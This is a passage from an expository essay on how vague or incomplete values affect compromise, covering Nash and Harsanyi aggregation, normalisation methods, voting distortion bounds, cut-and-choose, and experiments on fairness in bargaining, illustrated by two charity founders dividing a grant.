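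In Fiji, for example, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of this seafood is toxic and especially risky for infants, but the women don't know this precisely and avoid it mostly because of the taboo. A woman who decided that she avoided the fish because they were dangerous would be wrong about her motive, though most of the fish are dangerous. From the belief that they were dangerous, she could work out that she shouldn't feed them to sick people either. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". The woman had no such belief until she made it up, so she hasn't discovered something that was already guiding her.

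Cushman compares the process to inverse reinforcement learning. People infer which beliefs and desires would have made their own action rational, given what else they know. Someone who recoils from a snake might conclude that snakes bite, but not that they shoot crossbows. People avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that their own action made sense, as Tom had to assume about Ruth's. Suppose Ruth now says that she voted for scholarships because the district has to keep its young people. She may not have had that aim when she voted, but her explanation could still reflect a norm she had absorbed from families in the district.

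*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a reply published with Cushman's article, argues that Cushman goes much too far in claiming that rationalisations are mostly right on average, because whether they help depends on the domain. They may not help in choosing between charitable projects. A person soon finds out if she has the wrong idea about a light switch, but the founders may never learn that a grant did no good. Also, the benefit Cushman has in mind is biological fitness, which isn't the charity's purpose.

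*Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy* (Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka, 2020) explains the benefit differently. If people come to act on the reasons they give, others can predict their behavior more easily. That would help Tom, who has to predict Ruth's next vote.

In *The rationale of rationalization*, Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020) broadly accept the idea of a useful fiction but find Cushman unclear about whether beliefs and desires are real. If even our ordinary talk of desires is partly a useful fiction, then the difference between a made-up desire and a real one is smaller than assumed in step 1. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford questions how strong the evidence for rationalization is. If that criticism is right, Cushman has less to explain, but the argument about vague values also loses some of its support.

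### Whether there is a fact to specify

Ruth's values are hard to find out, and on some questions she may not have any, because people construct some preferences only when someone asks. In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted this possibility with the view that people have well-formed answers to most questions about what they want, and that a researcher therefore only has to ask clearly.

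In 1995, Slovic reviewed the evidence that people construct their preferences. Much of it came from experiments with two bets, one offering a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first bet but ask for more money to part with the second. The method of asking therefore seems to influence the preference people form, since choosing and pricing should reveal the same ranking if people were consulting one they already had.

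Answers to the easy kidney questions hardly changed, so we can't conclude that people construct all their preferences from scratch. Ruth may likewise firmly prefer two clinics to none but have no preference yet between a clinic and some amount of dignity. If the economist puts a number on that trade-off, the number will partly depend on how the economist asked about it.

Some gaps may remain however carefully a person thinks. Suppose Tom has compared one clinic with three legal offices and finds neither option better. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to the offices, such as a better photocopier, should make him prefer them, but it doesn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like these are "on a par", which is a way for things to compare besides being better, worse or equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative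 than some very bad sculptor. Imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly better than the one before, that starts with the bad sculptor and ends with Michelangelo. It would be strange if one small step made comparison with Mozart impossible, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, though neither is better and they aren't equal.

John Broome, another philosopher, attributes this kind of hesitation to vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and there may be no exact number of legal offices at which they become better than a clinic. For some numbers of offices, it is neither true nor false that they are better. Broome argues that this kind of vagueness rules out cases in which it is definitely false that either option is better and also false that they are equal. His argument relies on a principle that other philosophers dispute: if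 it is false that the offices are better, but not false that the clinic is better, then the clinic is better.

If Chang is right, Tom's options compare in a definite way, but a single utility function can't express it, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. If Broome is right, many utility functions describe Tom equally well and none is the correct one. In both cases the economist could still record which comparisons are settled and which aren't.

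Tom would behave much the same way if he hadn't finished thinking, so perhaps his values are whatever he would settle on if he knew more and had longer to reflect. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the view that what people should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. He finds the view attractive, but doubts that anyone has a single idealised version.

The order in which a person learns things may affect what she ends up valuing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers will say it opened their eyes, though people who haven't read it may call it brainwashing. On this view, no independent truth about value could settle whether the idealised person should read it.

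We could let the actual person decide how to idealise herself, but she may be torn about that too, or choose a method she would later regret. Letting her idealised self decide is circular, because we first need to know which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one the best voting procedure would select.

Different methods might all lead to the same values. Even if they don't, Carlsmith expects them to agree about some things, since hardly any plausible version of him would devote his life to eating bricks. Similarly, plausible versions of Ruth probably wouldn't want the £200,000 spent on a statue of herself. Where the versions disagree, Carlsmith thinks the person has to choose, and that her choice partly creates her values. If better-informed versions of Ruth would disagree about scholarships, Tom can't discover her true view by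 asking more skilfully. He can ask her to decide and bargain on that basis, though she might have decided differently after reading different books.

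## What a formal compromise needs to know about each side

Step 3 of the argument is that vague values permit only a vague compromise. Whether that is true depends on how much information about Ruth and Tom a formal procedure requires, which varies greatly between procedures.

Suppose the donor offers three plans for the £200,000: two clinics, two legal offices, or one of each. The founders must pick one plan outright. If they can't agree, the donor keeps the money, which is the no-deal outcome. The economist questions the founders again to find out how strongly each prefers each plan to no deal, which is set at 0. Ruth's answers give two clinics a score of 1, the mixed plan 0.7 and two legal offices 0.2. Tom's answers give two legal offices 1 and two clinics 0.2. He wavers about the mixed plan, so the economist can only place it between 0.4 and 0.8.

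### Three rules and one vague number

The economist could add the founders' numbers and choose the plan with the largest total. The economist could also multiply Ruth's gain over the no-deal outcome by Tom's and choose the plan with the largest product. A third option is to compare the two founders' gains under each plan and choose the plan where the smaller gain is largest.

| Plan | Ruth's gain | Tom's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
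|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clinics | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One of each | 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.28 to 0.56 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Two legal offices | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The product rule and the smaller-gain rule both pick the mixed plan wherever Tom's value lies in the range. The sum rule picks it only if Tom's value is above 0.5. Two of the three rules therefore produce a definite agreement from a vague description of Tom, so step 3 is false as a general claim.

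If Ruth wavers too, and her value for the mixed plan could also be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, the product might be as low as 0.16, so the product rule no longer always picks the mixed plan. The smaller-gain rule still always picks it, because each founder would gain at least 0.4.

The example favours the mixed plan because each of the other plans leaves one founder with very little. If Ruth and Tom each valued the other's favourite at 0.5 instead of 0.2, and Ruth still valued the mixed plan at 0.7, the product rule would select the mixed plan only if Tom valued it above about 0.71. Under the smaller-gain rule, he would have to value it above 0.5. Vague numbers give a definite answer when the gaps between the options are larger than the vagueness, but there is no guarantee that Ruth and Tom's gaps will be that large.

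Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that only the product rule satisfies a few conditions on a reasonable bargain. The parties should never settle for one agreement if another would make them both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would choose an agreement from a long list, they should still choose it from a shorter list that includes it. Nash treats each person's scale as arbitrary once "no deal" is set to zero, so doubling all of Tom's numbers must not change which agreement is chosen.

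Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns five objects, and Jack, who owns four. Under the product rule, which picks the trade with the largest product of gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. Doubling Jack's numbers would double every product, so the same trade would still have the largest. Maximizing the sum of the gains gives a different result. The largest possible sum is 18, and one of the trades that reaches it leaves Bill 20 better off and Jack 2 worse off than with no trade.

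Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, can accurately compare their own desires, and fully know each other's tastes. The charity example shows that his rule can sometimes give an answer with much less information. But applying it does require knowing what no deal is worth to each side. Suppose Ruth has found another donor, so that no deal is now worth 0.5 to her. She would refuse two legal offices. Two clinics would now have a product of 0.1, and the mixed plan would have a product of 0.2 times Tom's value for it, so the product rule would pick the mixed plan only if Tom valued it above 0.5. The smaller-gain rule would no longer distinguish between the two. Tom may be able to manage without knowing exactly what Ruth thinks of the mixed plan and still need to know what she would do if the talks failed.

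The ban on lotteries also matters. Nash's theory lets people agree to decide by lottery, and a coin toss between two clinics and two legal offices is worth 0.6 to each founder on average, with a product of 0.36. If Ruth and Tom could choose any lottery over the three plans, the product rule would pick the mixed plan outright only if Tom's value were at least about 0.58. The smaller-gain rule would almost always pick a lottery, with odds that depended on Tom's exact value. Real founders might well refuse to decide by chance, which would make the formal problem easier.

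### Comparing Ruth's gains with Tom's

The smaller-gain rule handles vague numbers best in this example, but unlike the product rule, it requires comparing the founders' scales. To say that Tom gains less than Ruth, the economist has to know how 0.4 on his scale compares with 0.7 on hers. The comparison can be rough, since even if both founders waver between 0.4 and 0.8, the rule picks the mixed plan as long as Tom's scale is off by less than a factor of two in either direction.

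Adding the numbers needs the same kind of comparison, and there is a well-known argument for adding. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that chooses on behalf of its members. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, restate the result. Suppose that a utility function describes how each founder ranks lotteries, and that another describes how the charity ranks them. Suppose also that whenever both founders like one lottery at least as much as another, the charity does too. Then, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice,

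charity's value = (Ruth's weight × Ruth's value) + (Tom's weight × Tom's value)

and neither weight is negative. Harsanyi's original proof contained an error, as Oesterheld notes, but others have since published correct ones.

The theorem explains why no choice of weights will make the sum pick the mixed plan if Tom values it at 0.4. A lottery with a 65 per cent chance of two clinics and a 35 per cent chance of two legal offices is worth 0.72 to Ruth and 0.48 to Tom, so both would prefer it to the mixed plan. A charity that respects that shared preference must rank at least one of the lottery's two outcomes above the mixed plan, even if nobody is allowed to hold the lottery. The product and smaller-gain rules pick the mixed plan anyway. Whether that counts against them depends on whether a fair chance of getting one's way is any comfort to the founder who loses. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey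 (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, object that welfare analysis based on Harsanyi's theorem may overlook how benefits are distributed. For example, the sum is 1.2 whether Ruth gets 1 and Tom gets 0.2 or each gets 0.6.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the founders agree about how likely things are. According to Danan and colleagues, the theorem generally becomes an impossibility result when they don't. If Ruth thinks a clinic will probably keep its doctor and Tom thinks it probably won't, the economist has to deal with that factual dispute before adding anything up.

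Above all, the theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be. Oesterheld points out that it even allows one person to have all the weight. Giving everybody a weight of 1 doesn't help, because choosing a scale for Tom's numbers amounts to choosing his weight. Doubling them would leave his preferences the same, but two legal offices would then easily beat two clinics in the sum.

People often compare strengths of preference. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of someone with a spare concert ticket who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. We estimate how much another person would enjoy something from their tastes, upbringing and experience. Harsanyi accepts that these estimates can be badly wrong, especially across cultures, but denies that this makes them meaningless. The method works least well for unusual enthusiasms. If a group claims to get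 great joy from a kind of abstract art that we don't enjoy, we may have no way to tell whether the claim is true. Comparing how much Ruth and Tom would each benefit from a hot meal is fairly easy. Comparing her concern for health with his concern for dignity is more like judging the group's joy in abstract art, although Ruth and Tom at least know each other.

### Scaling by a formula

Some economists and philosophers would rather use a formula to put everyone on a common scale. The simplest formula gives each person's worst outcome a 0 and their best outcome a 1. Ruth's and Tom's numbers already fit this scale if we count no deal as the worst outcome, but we still can't work out the sum because Tom's number is vague.

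Oesterheld's more serious objection is that some people would do better to refuse such a compromise. If a beggar and a millionaire with different aims get equal weight, the millionaire gives up half her resources for the beggar's aims and receives little in return. Equal resources don't remove the problem. One person might care mostly about a single outcome that is rarely within reach, while another sorts all outcomes into good and bad and cares only which kind occurs. On the 0-to-1 scale, most everyday decisions make a large difference to the second person and hardly any to the first, so the second nearly always gets their way.

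Variance normalisation is meant to correct this. It equalises the variance of people's numbers (the average squared distance from their mean) instead of the distance between best and worst. Suppose the charity has ten possible projects. Tom gives five of them 1 and five of them 0. Ruth gives one project 1, another 0, four projects 0.6 and four 0.4. Both sets of numbers run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, but Tom's variance is 0.25 and Ruth's only 0.058. To equalise the variances, the economist would multiply Ruth's numbers by about 2.1. Most of Ruth's choices are between a 0.4 project and a 0.6 project, and that difference would then count about twice as much against Tom's wishes.

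Oesterheld calls this a promising approach and cites a 2013 result by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which shows that, under certain assumptions, only variance normalisation gives everybody the same voting power. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends the method in more detail as a way to give each side an "equal say". It mainly considers a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same for two people. One argument treats each side's numbers as a point in space and makes the two sides equally distant from complete indifference, where every option gets the same number. With ordinary distance, this means giving them equal variance. A less familiar measure of distance would lead back to the 0-to-1 scale, so this argument rules out some methods but doesn't single out variance normalisation. A second argument, based on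 how much each side would expect to gain from a little extra voting weight, also leads to equal variance.

The version of variance normalisation that the paper prefers needs far more information than Ruth and Tom have. The economist could easily calculate the variance over just the plans on the table. But the paper proves that any method of this kind can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. Such a method also prevents anyone from saying that today's decision matters more to them than yesterday's. The paper therefore calculates the variance over all the decisions that might come up, weighted by how likely they are. It acknowledges that people will often have very little idea where an option falls in that range, but says it is describing what would be correct, not a method for people to use.

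Equalising the variance doesn't protect the millionaire either, because the formula leaves out what she would have had without a deal. Oesterheld's own proposal measures each party's gain from that baseline and sets the weights so that every party has the same expected gain. This still requires comparing gains between people, but a mistake in the comparison would only make the gains unequal, and everybody would still gain something.

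Such weights don't always exist. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three people own some vanilla and strawberry cake and like the flavours in different proportions. They could swap cake so that all three were better off. But maximising a weighted sum means giving all of each flavour to whoever gets the most weighted value from it, so at least one person ends up with no cake unless two people's weighted values are exactly tied. Oesterheld also leaves open what counts as having no compromise, and whether people who bring more resources should gain more.

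### Keeping the range instead of picking a number

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published a way to describe someone like Tom exactly. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells had reached the same result in 1998. Tom has incomplete preferences, which means that he leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. Provided that his preferences meet the other standard conditions for having a utility function, a whole set of utility functions describes him:

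Tom likes lottery P at least as much as lottery Q exactly when every function in his set gives P at least as high an average as Q.

Tom's set contains one function for each value of the mixed plan from 0.4 to 0.8. In every function, the mixed plan has a higher value than two clinics and a lower value than two legal offices, so he ranks those pairs. A coin toss between the other two plans is worth 0.6 to him, which is above the mixed plan's value in some functions and below it in others, so he leaves that pair unranked. The set shows exactly which comparisons he has settled, even though it gives only a range for the mixed plan's value.

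Danan and colleagues extended Harsanyi's theorem to people like this. Suppose again that the charity follows the founders whenever both like one lottery at least as much as another. Given a further technical condition, the charity's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums, each combining one function from Ruth's set with one from Tom's.

The charity could use every function in Tom's set. With equal weights, the mixed plan's total would then range from 1.1 to 1.5, and the charity could not rank it against the other two plans, which each total 1.2. Here vague values do produce a vague compromise, as stated in step 3. But the theorem also allows a group to have complete preferences when none of its members do. The founders could agree to treat Tom's value as 0.6, which gives the mixed plan a total of 1.3. This respects every preference they share and yields a definite choice, but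 it is partly arbitrary, since nothing in Tom's values singles out 0.6 and a different figure might have led to a different plan. Danan and colleagues note that incompleteness also makes the weights less certain, because different combinations of weights and functions can produce the same compromise.

They give two reasons why a set might contain more than one function. The person may be undecided, or may have complete preferences that observers know only in part. If Tom's case is the second, the economist doesn't need to know his exact number. For the sum, it only matters whether the number is above or below 0.5, and the economist can find that out by asking whether he would prefer the mixed plan to a lottery with a three in eight chance of two legal offices and a five in eight chance of two clinics. Anyone who uses a formal rule can work backwards like this to find the few comparisons that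 would change its answer.

The experiments with kidney patients suggest that Tom's answer will be least stable if his true value is close to 0.5. In that case, choosing the wrong plan because of an error in his answer would lower the total only slightly, since all three plans have totals near 1.2. This may not reassure Ruth and Tom, because choosing two clinics over the mixed plan would raise Ruth from 0.7 to 1 and lower Tom from 0.5 to 0.2 without changing the total.

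### What a ranking leaves out

People's rankings are often steadier than their ratings, as the philosophers' verdicts on the runaway train showed, so a rule that needed only rankings would be useful. In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of how much value such a rule could lose, which they called distortion. It is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total value to the total value of the option the rule picks, given any values consistent with the rankings. A distortion of 3 means that the best option is never worth more than three times as much as the chosen one.

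Rankings don't set a scale for people's values, so researchers usually assume that each person's numbers are never negative and add up to 1. On that assumption, the charity's mixed plan is the riskiest choice, even though it looks like the obvious compromise. Ruth ranks two clinics first and two legal offices last, and Tom does the reverse. Their rankings allow for the possibility that each values only their favourite plan and gives the others 0. The mixed plan would then be worthless to both, so the ratio of the best plan's total value to the chosen plan's has no limit. Picking Ruth's favourite is safer, because she must value it at 1/3 or more and no plan can total more than 4/3, so the ratio is at most 4. A coin toss between the two favourites is safer still, because its average total is at least half the best one.

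The founders may well know that they would both be fairly happy with the mixed plan. Though vague, this gives the economist information that an exact ranking leaves out. The earlier range of 0.4 to 0.8 was enough to choose the mixed plan with confidence under two of the rules, whereas a ranking, however accurate, gives no assurance that the plan is any good.

In large groups, the loss, or distortion, grows with the number of options. Shah's *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) reports that the lowest possible distortion grows with the square of the number of options for rules that pick a single option, but only with the square root for rules that may use a lottery. With 100 options, the square is 10,000 and the square root is 10, though the actual distortion also depends on constants that these growth rates omit. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) treats both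 rates as settled and calculates the exact distortion of a given rule.

The distortion falls sharply if each person also says exactly how much they value one or two of the options. Shah also describes work on how best to use a fixed amount of information per person. It found that a short, well-designed message can lead to a better choice than a much longer ranked ballot. The economist would do better to spend ten minutes asking Ruth and Tom how much they like the mixed plan than to have them rank fifty minor variations of it.

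Much better guarantees are possible if we assume that people and options are points in the same space, and that the distance between a person and an option measures how bad the option is for that person. Everyone's losses are then on the same scale. Metric distortion is the worst-case ratio of the chosen option's average distance to the best option's. Suppose two people, Ruth and Tom, are choosing between clinics and legal offices, which are a distance of 1 apart. Ruth might be at the clinics and Tom halfway between the two options, so that the average distance is 1/4 for clinics and 3/4 for legal offices. But their rankings would be the same if Tom were at the legal offices and Ruth were halfway, and then the averages would be reversed. Whichever option a rule picks from these rankings, its average distance could therefore be three times that of the other. A coin toss gives an expected average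 distance of 1/2 in either case, which is twice the best.

For rules that pick one option, 3 is also the best possible guarantee in larger groups, and computer scientists have found rules that achieve it. Lotteries do better, and during 2026 researchers nearly worked out how much better. No rule can guarantee less than 2.1126. The best known guarantee was 2.753 from 2024 until two independent papers lowered it to 2.5 and Shah lowered it to 2.1441. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) then reached 2.1248, with a proof whose main ideas came from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gets below 3 with lotteries between just two of the options, which would be easier to explain to a committee.

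The table shows how the guarantee for rules that can use lotteries depends on the information the rule receives. The first-choice figure is from *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026), and the others are from *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026).

| What the rule knows | Best guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|
| Which option in each pair has a majority | 4 |
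| Everyone's first choice | 3 − 2/(number of options) |
| What share of people prefer each option in each pair | 3 |
| How people, taken together, rank each group of three options | 7/3, or about 2.33 |
| Everyone's full ranking | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

So a rule can guarantee a reasonable result without information about how strongly anyone feels, as long as the shared space represents the disagreement fairly. Cai and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that nobody has to know what the space looks like to apply the rule, because the guarantee holds for every space that fits the rankings. That defense is good for voters spread along a political spectrum but less convincing for Ruth and Tom, because the shared scale already assumes how her concerns compare with his. All these results also take the sum or average as the goal, so they don't guarantee that Tom will do better than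 he would with no deal.

### Letting one side divide and the other choose

Parents use a formal procedure to divide a cake between two children without asking either to describe their values through reasons, numbers or rankings. One child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. If the cutter makes two pieces that she values equally, she is sure to get exactly half the cake by her own standards. The chooser takes the piece he prefers, so he gets at least half by his.

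Ruth and Tom could use this for anything they can divide and then control separately. Say the charity has a nurse and a hall for ten days a month each. Ruth splits these days into two bundles, and Tom picks the one his projects will use. This suits people who can choose between concrete bundles but can't say why, and the earlier experiments suggest many people are like that.

The guarantee can fall far short of the best available deal. Suppose Ruth only wants the nurse and Tom only wants the hall, but neither knows what the other wants. To be safe, Ruth puts five days of each into both bundles, and each founder gets half of what they want. If they had known each other's values, each could have had everything they wanted. Ruth could gamble by putting all the nurse's days in one bundle and all the hall's in the other, but if Tom wanted the nurse too, he would take that bundle and leave her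 with nothing she wants.

Knowledge also gives the cutter an advantage. If Ruth knows that Tom only wants the hall, and has some use for it herself, she can put four hall days and all ten of the nurse's days in one bundle and the other six hall days in the second. Tom will take the second bundle, which is worth slightly more than half to him, and Ruth will get nearly everything she wanted. If she knows nothing about him, she is usually better off as the chooser. They could toss a coin for the roles, but that wouldn't recover what they lose by not knowing each other's values.

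The cutter must also be able to tell when two bundles are equally good, which is hard for someone with incomplete preferences. Ruth may find many ways to divide the days that leave neither bundle clearly better. She will then get a bundle she doesn't consider worse than the other, which is a weaker guarantee than getting half the value. Tom's task is easier because he only has to pick one of the two bundles, but if the choice is close, he might pick differently next week.

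Cut-and-choose doesn't help with the donor's three plans. The founders have to share one plan, and Tom gains nothing by choosing if Ruth may write both options, because she could offer him two clinics in the north of the district or two in the south. Even if the donor let them split the money, Ruth might care what Tom did with his half. If she thinks the legal office will frighten patients away from her clinic, the value of her share depends on how he spends his, and cut-and-choose no longer guarantees her half the total value.

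## Bargaining experiments on whether a sense of fairness is enough

Step 4 of the argument is that fairness intuitions suffice in most negotiations, so people can manage without a formal procedure. Economists have tested how well such intuitions work by having people divide money, usually with both getting nothing if they fail to agree. These experiments avoid much of the difficulty of Ruth and Tom's problem, since everybody wants money and can count it. If fairness intuitions often failed even in these experiments, they would be a poor substitute for a procedure.

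### Equal shares without a formula

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other (the responder) accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept even the smallest offer, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. Yet *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports that offers in most experiments average 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, that half is often the most common offer, and that responders often reject offers below 20 per cent.

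Similarly, bargainers outside the laboratory often propose the midpoint between the two latest offers, in dealings as different as eBay sales, rickshaw fares in India and international tariffs. So people seem to converge on equal division without a formula, although splitting the difference favours whoever opened with the more extreme demand.

What counts as an equal split is less obvious when the two sides stand to gain different amounts. In experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues, two players at separate computers divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, but one player's prize was larger. The players could send each other messages and proposals, and if they hadn't agreed by a deadline, both got nothing.

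In Roth and Murnighan's *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), two players bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, which set each player's chance of winning their own prize. One prize was $20 and the other was $5. With 50 tickets each, the players have the same chance of winning, but their average winnings are $10 and $2.50. For both to average $4, the $20 player must get 20 tickets and the $5 player 80. Nash's product rule gives them 50 tickets each whatever the prizes are, because it ignores the scale of each person's utilities.

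All players knew their own prize, and Roth and Murnighan varied which players also knew the other's prize. Agreements were mostly close to 50 tickets each when the $5 player didn't know both prizes, and moved towards equal average winnings when that player did. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford University, gives the share of pairs who failed to agree. In the middle column, the instructions told both players who would learn what. In the last column, they told each player only that the other might or might not know both prizes.

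| Who knew both prizes | Failed, knowledge public | Failed, knowledge not public |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

At least two-thirds of pairs agreed in every condition, which fits the claim about most negotiations. But when a pair failed to agree, both players lost everything. We also can't infer from these rates how often people agree in everyday life, because the researchers chose the prizes so that two ideas of equality would conflict.

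Failures were rarest when neither player knew the other's prize, probably because an equal split of the tickets was then the only equal split they could see. They were most common when only the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player couldn't tell that they did. The $5 player then has a reason to ask for more than half the tickets, but the $20 player can't check it. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) summarises the result as more failures when knowledge was not public, but this was true only when the $5 player knew both prizes.

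Some visible inequalities did not affect the bargaining. In an earlier experiment, Roth and colleagues stated the prizes in chips and told each player how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth. Roth and Schoumaker report that players still agreed on roughly equal chances of winning, however many chips each could win. The review by Isoni and colleagues instead describes the result as equal average winnings in chips, but Roth's account is probably more reliable because he helped run the experiment.

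Ruth and Tom could find better trades if they knew more about each other's values, as the example of the nurse and the hall showed. But the lottery experiments suggest that this knowledge can also give them a second standard of fairness to argue about.

### Obvious agreements that need not be fair

People can also agree without consulting their sense of fairness. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that bargainers look for an agreement that stands out, so that each side expects the other to expect it. In his example, two army commanders both want to halt without a battle but can't talk to each other. A river between them is an obvious place to stop, even if one army ends up with more land. Economists call such an agreement a focal point.

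In a 1992 experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, Judith Mehta and colleagues gave pairs of players cards that included four aces, which together were worth £10. Each player demanded part of the £10 and got it only if the two demands came to no more than £10. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one player held three aces and the other held one, they could split the money equally or by aces, £7.50 to £2.50. Of the players with one ace, 48 per cent demanded £5 and 33 per cent £2.50. Of those with three, 52 per cent demanded £5, 12 per cent £7.50 and 24 per cent £6. A demand of £6, apparently a compromise between the two splits, leaves both players with nothing if the other demands £5. If one-ace and three-ace players were paired at random, that combination alone would make about one negotiation in nine fail.

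Focal points work best when people don't care which agreement they reach. Vincent Crawford and colleagues (2008) had players choose between two options, labelled X and Y, and paid them only if their choices matched. When both options paid everyone $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players paired at random would match 64 per cent of the time. When one option paid the first player more and the other paid the second player more, the chance of a match fell below the 50 per cent that tossing coins would give. It was 38 per cent with payments of $5.10 and $5, 46 per cent with $6 and $5, and 47 per cent with $10 and $5.

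Hiding the other side's payoffs doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues' *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019), players who knew only their own payoffs still let these influence their choices, although this couldn't help them coordinate. Clues such as labels had only small effects on how often they coordinated.

Clues helped more in an earlier experiment, *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), in which players claimed objects from a shared stock. Clues that linked particular players to particular objects helped them to avoid waste, even when no efficient division was equal, but systematically gave some players more than others. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) found that players were more likely to claim nearby discs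 than distant ones, but that some players whom the layout favoured didn't take the advantage. They may have felt that they didn't deserve it, in which case a sense of fairness would have got in the way of an easy agreement.

A chance to talk makes agreement much easier, though not necessarily fairer. In 1993, Russell Cooper and colleagues studied a game in which players could agree on either 600 points for the first player and 200 for the second, or the reverse. Without messages, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome only 19 per cent of the time. When only the first player could send a non-binding message, pairs reached it 96 per cent of the time, so the first player nearly always got three times as much as the second.

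Past deals can serve as focal points too. Roth and Schoumaker had people play 25 games in which two players bargained over lottery tickets, one for a $40 prize and the other for a $10 prize. Two groups played the first 15 games against a computer without knowing it. One group learned to expect an equal split of the tickets, and the other learned to expect about 20 for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player. In the last ten games, people played against others from their own group and could see how each opponent had recently bargained. Those with different expectations earned different amounts, and both patterns could sustain themselves. So if Tom gives way on the charity's first three grants, both founders may expect him to give way on the fourth, whether or not they think it fair.

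### Judging by an agreement that nobody made

Oesterheld needs fairness intuitions to work even between people who have no contact. A group of psychologists has evidence that people sometimes judge what is right by imagining a negotiation. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, call this virtual bargaining. (The first author is Sydney Levine, not the Peter Levine of Oesterheld's footnote.)

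One example is a game in which two players try to choose the same option without talking. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Both can see that the first player would never agree to B in a discussion, so both choose A.

In their first experiment, 360 people judged whether Hank could accept a rich stranger's offer of money to damage a neighbour's property. The ten kinds of damage ranged from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. The stranger offered between $100 and $1 million, except in one version where Hank had to act to save his son's life. Another 100 people estimated how much the neighbour would want for allowing each kind of damage. Participants were more likely to think Hank could accept when the stranger offered more and when the neighbour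 would want less.

These results could also mean that participants wanted the largest total benefit. In a second experiment with 163 people, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint Steve's house, and Hank can't contact Steve. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house somebody repainted by mistake. If total benefit were all that mattered, Hank should take the money and give it to charity, but fewer than 2 per cent chose this. If he only felt sorry for people with repainted houses, he should treat Steve and Carol alike. Instead, 42 per cent said he should accept and pay only Steve, about 10 per cent said he should pay both, and nobody said he should pay only Carol. This fits virtual bargaining, because Steve is the one whose consent Hank needs but can't get.

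In two further experiments with 727 people in total, Hank knew that his neighbour was either reasonable and likely to agree, or unreasonable and likely to refuse even a deal in his own interest. Participants more often told Hank to accept and share the money if the neighbour was reasonable. The difference was borderline in the first experiment but clear in the larger second one.

This supports step 4 by showing that people can come up with a plausible deal for a strange new situation without a formula. But nobody negotiated in these experiments, so they don't show how often real parties would agree. The participants disagreed with one another. In the first experiment, 59.7 per cent rejected every offer they saw. In the second, 42 per cent said Hank should refuse, and 42 per cent said he should pay only Steve. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of those who refused may also have imagined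 a negotiation, but with a neighbour who would be furious.

Participants disagreed about the money too. Many thought Hank should give the neighbour half, and others thought he should only cover the damage. If the stranger pays $1 million and repainting the mailbox costs $50, the neighbour gets $500,000 under the first view and $50 under the second. Hank might sincerely imagine that they would agree on $50, while his neighbour imagines that they would agree on $500,000. This kind of mistake is easy to make because people tend to regard their own view as the objective one.

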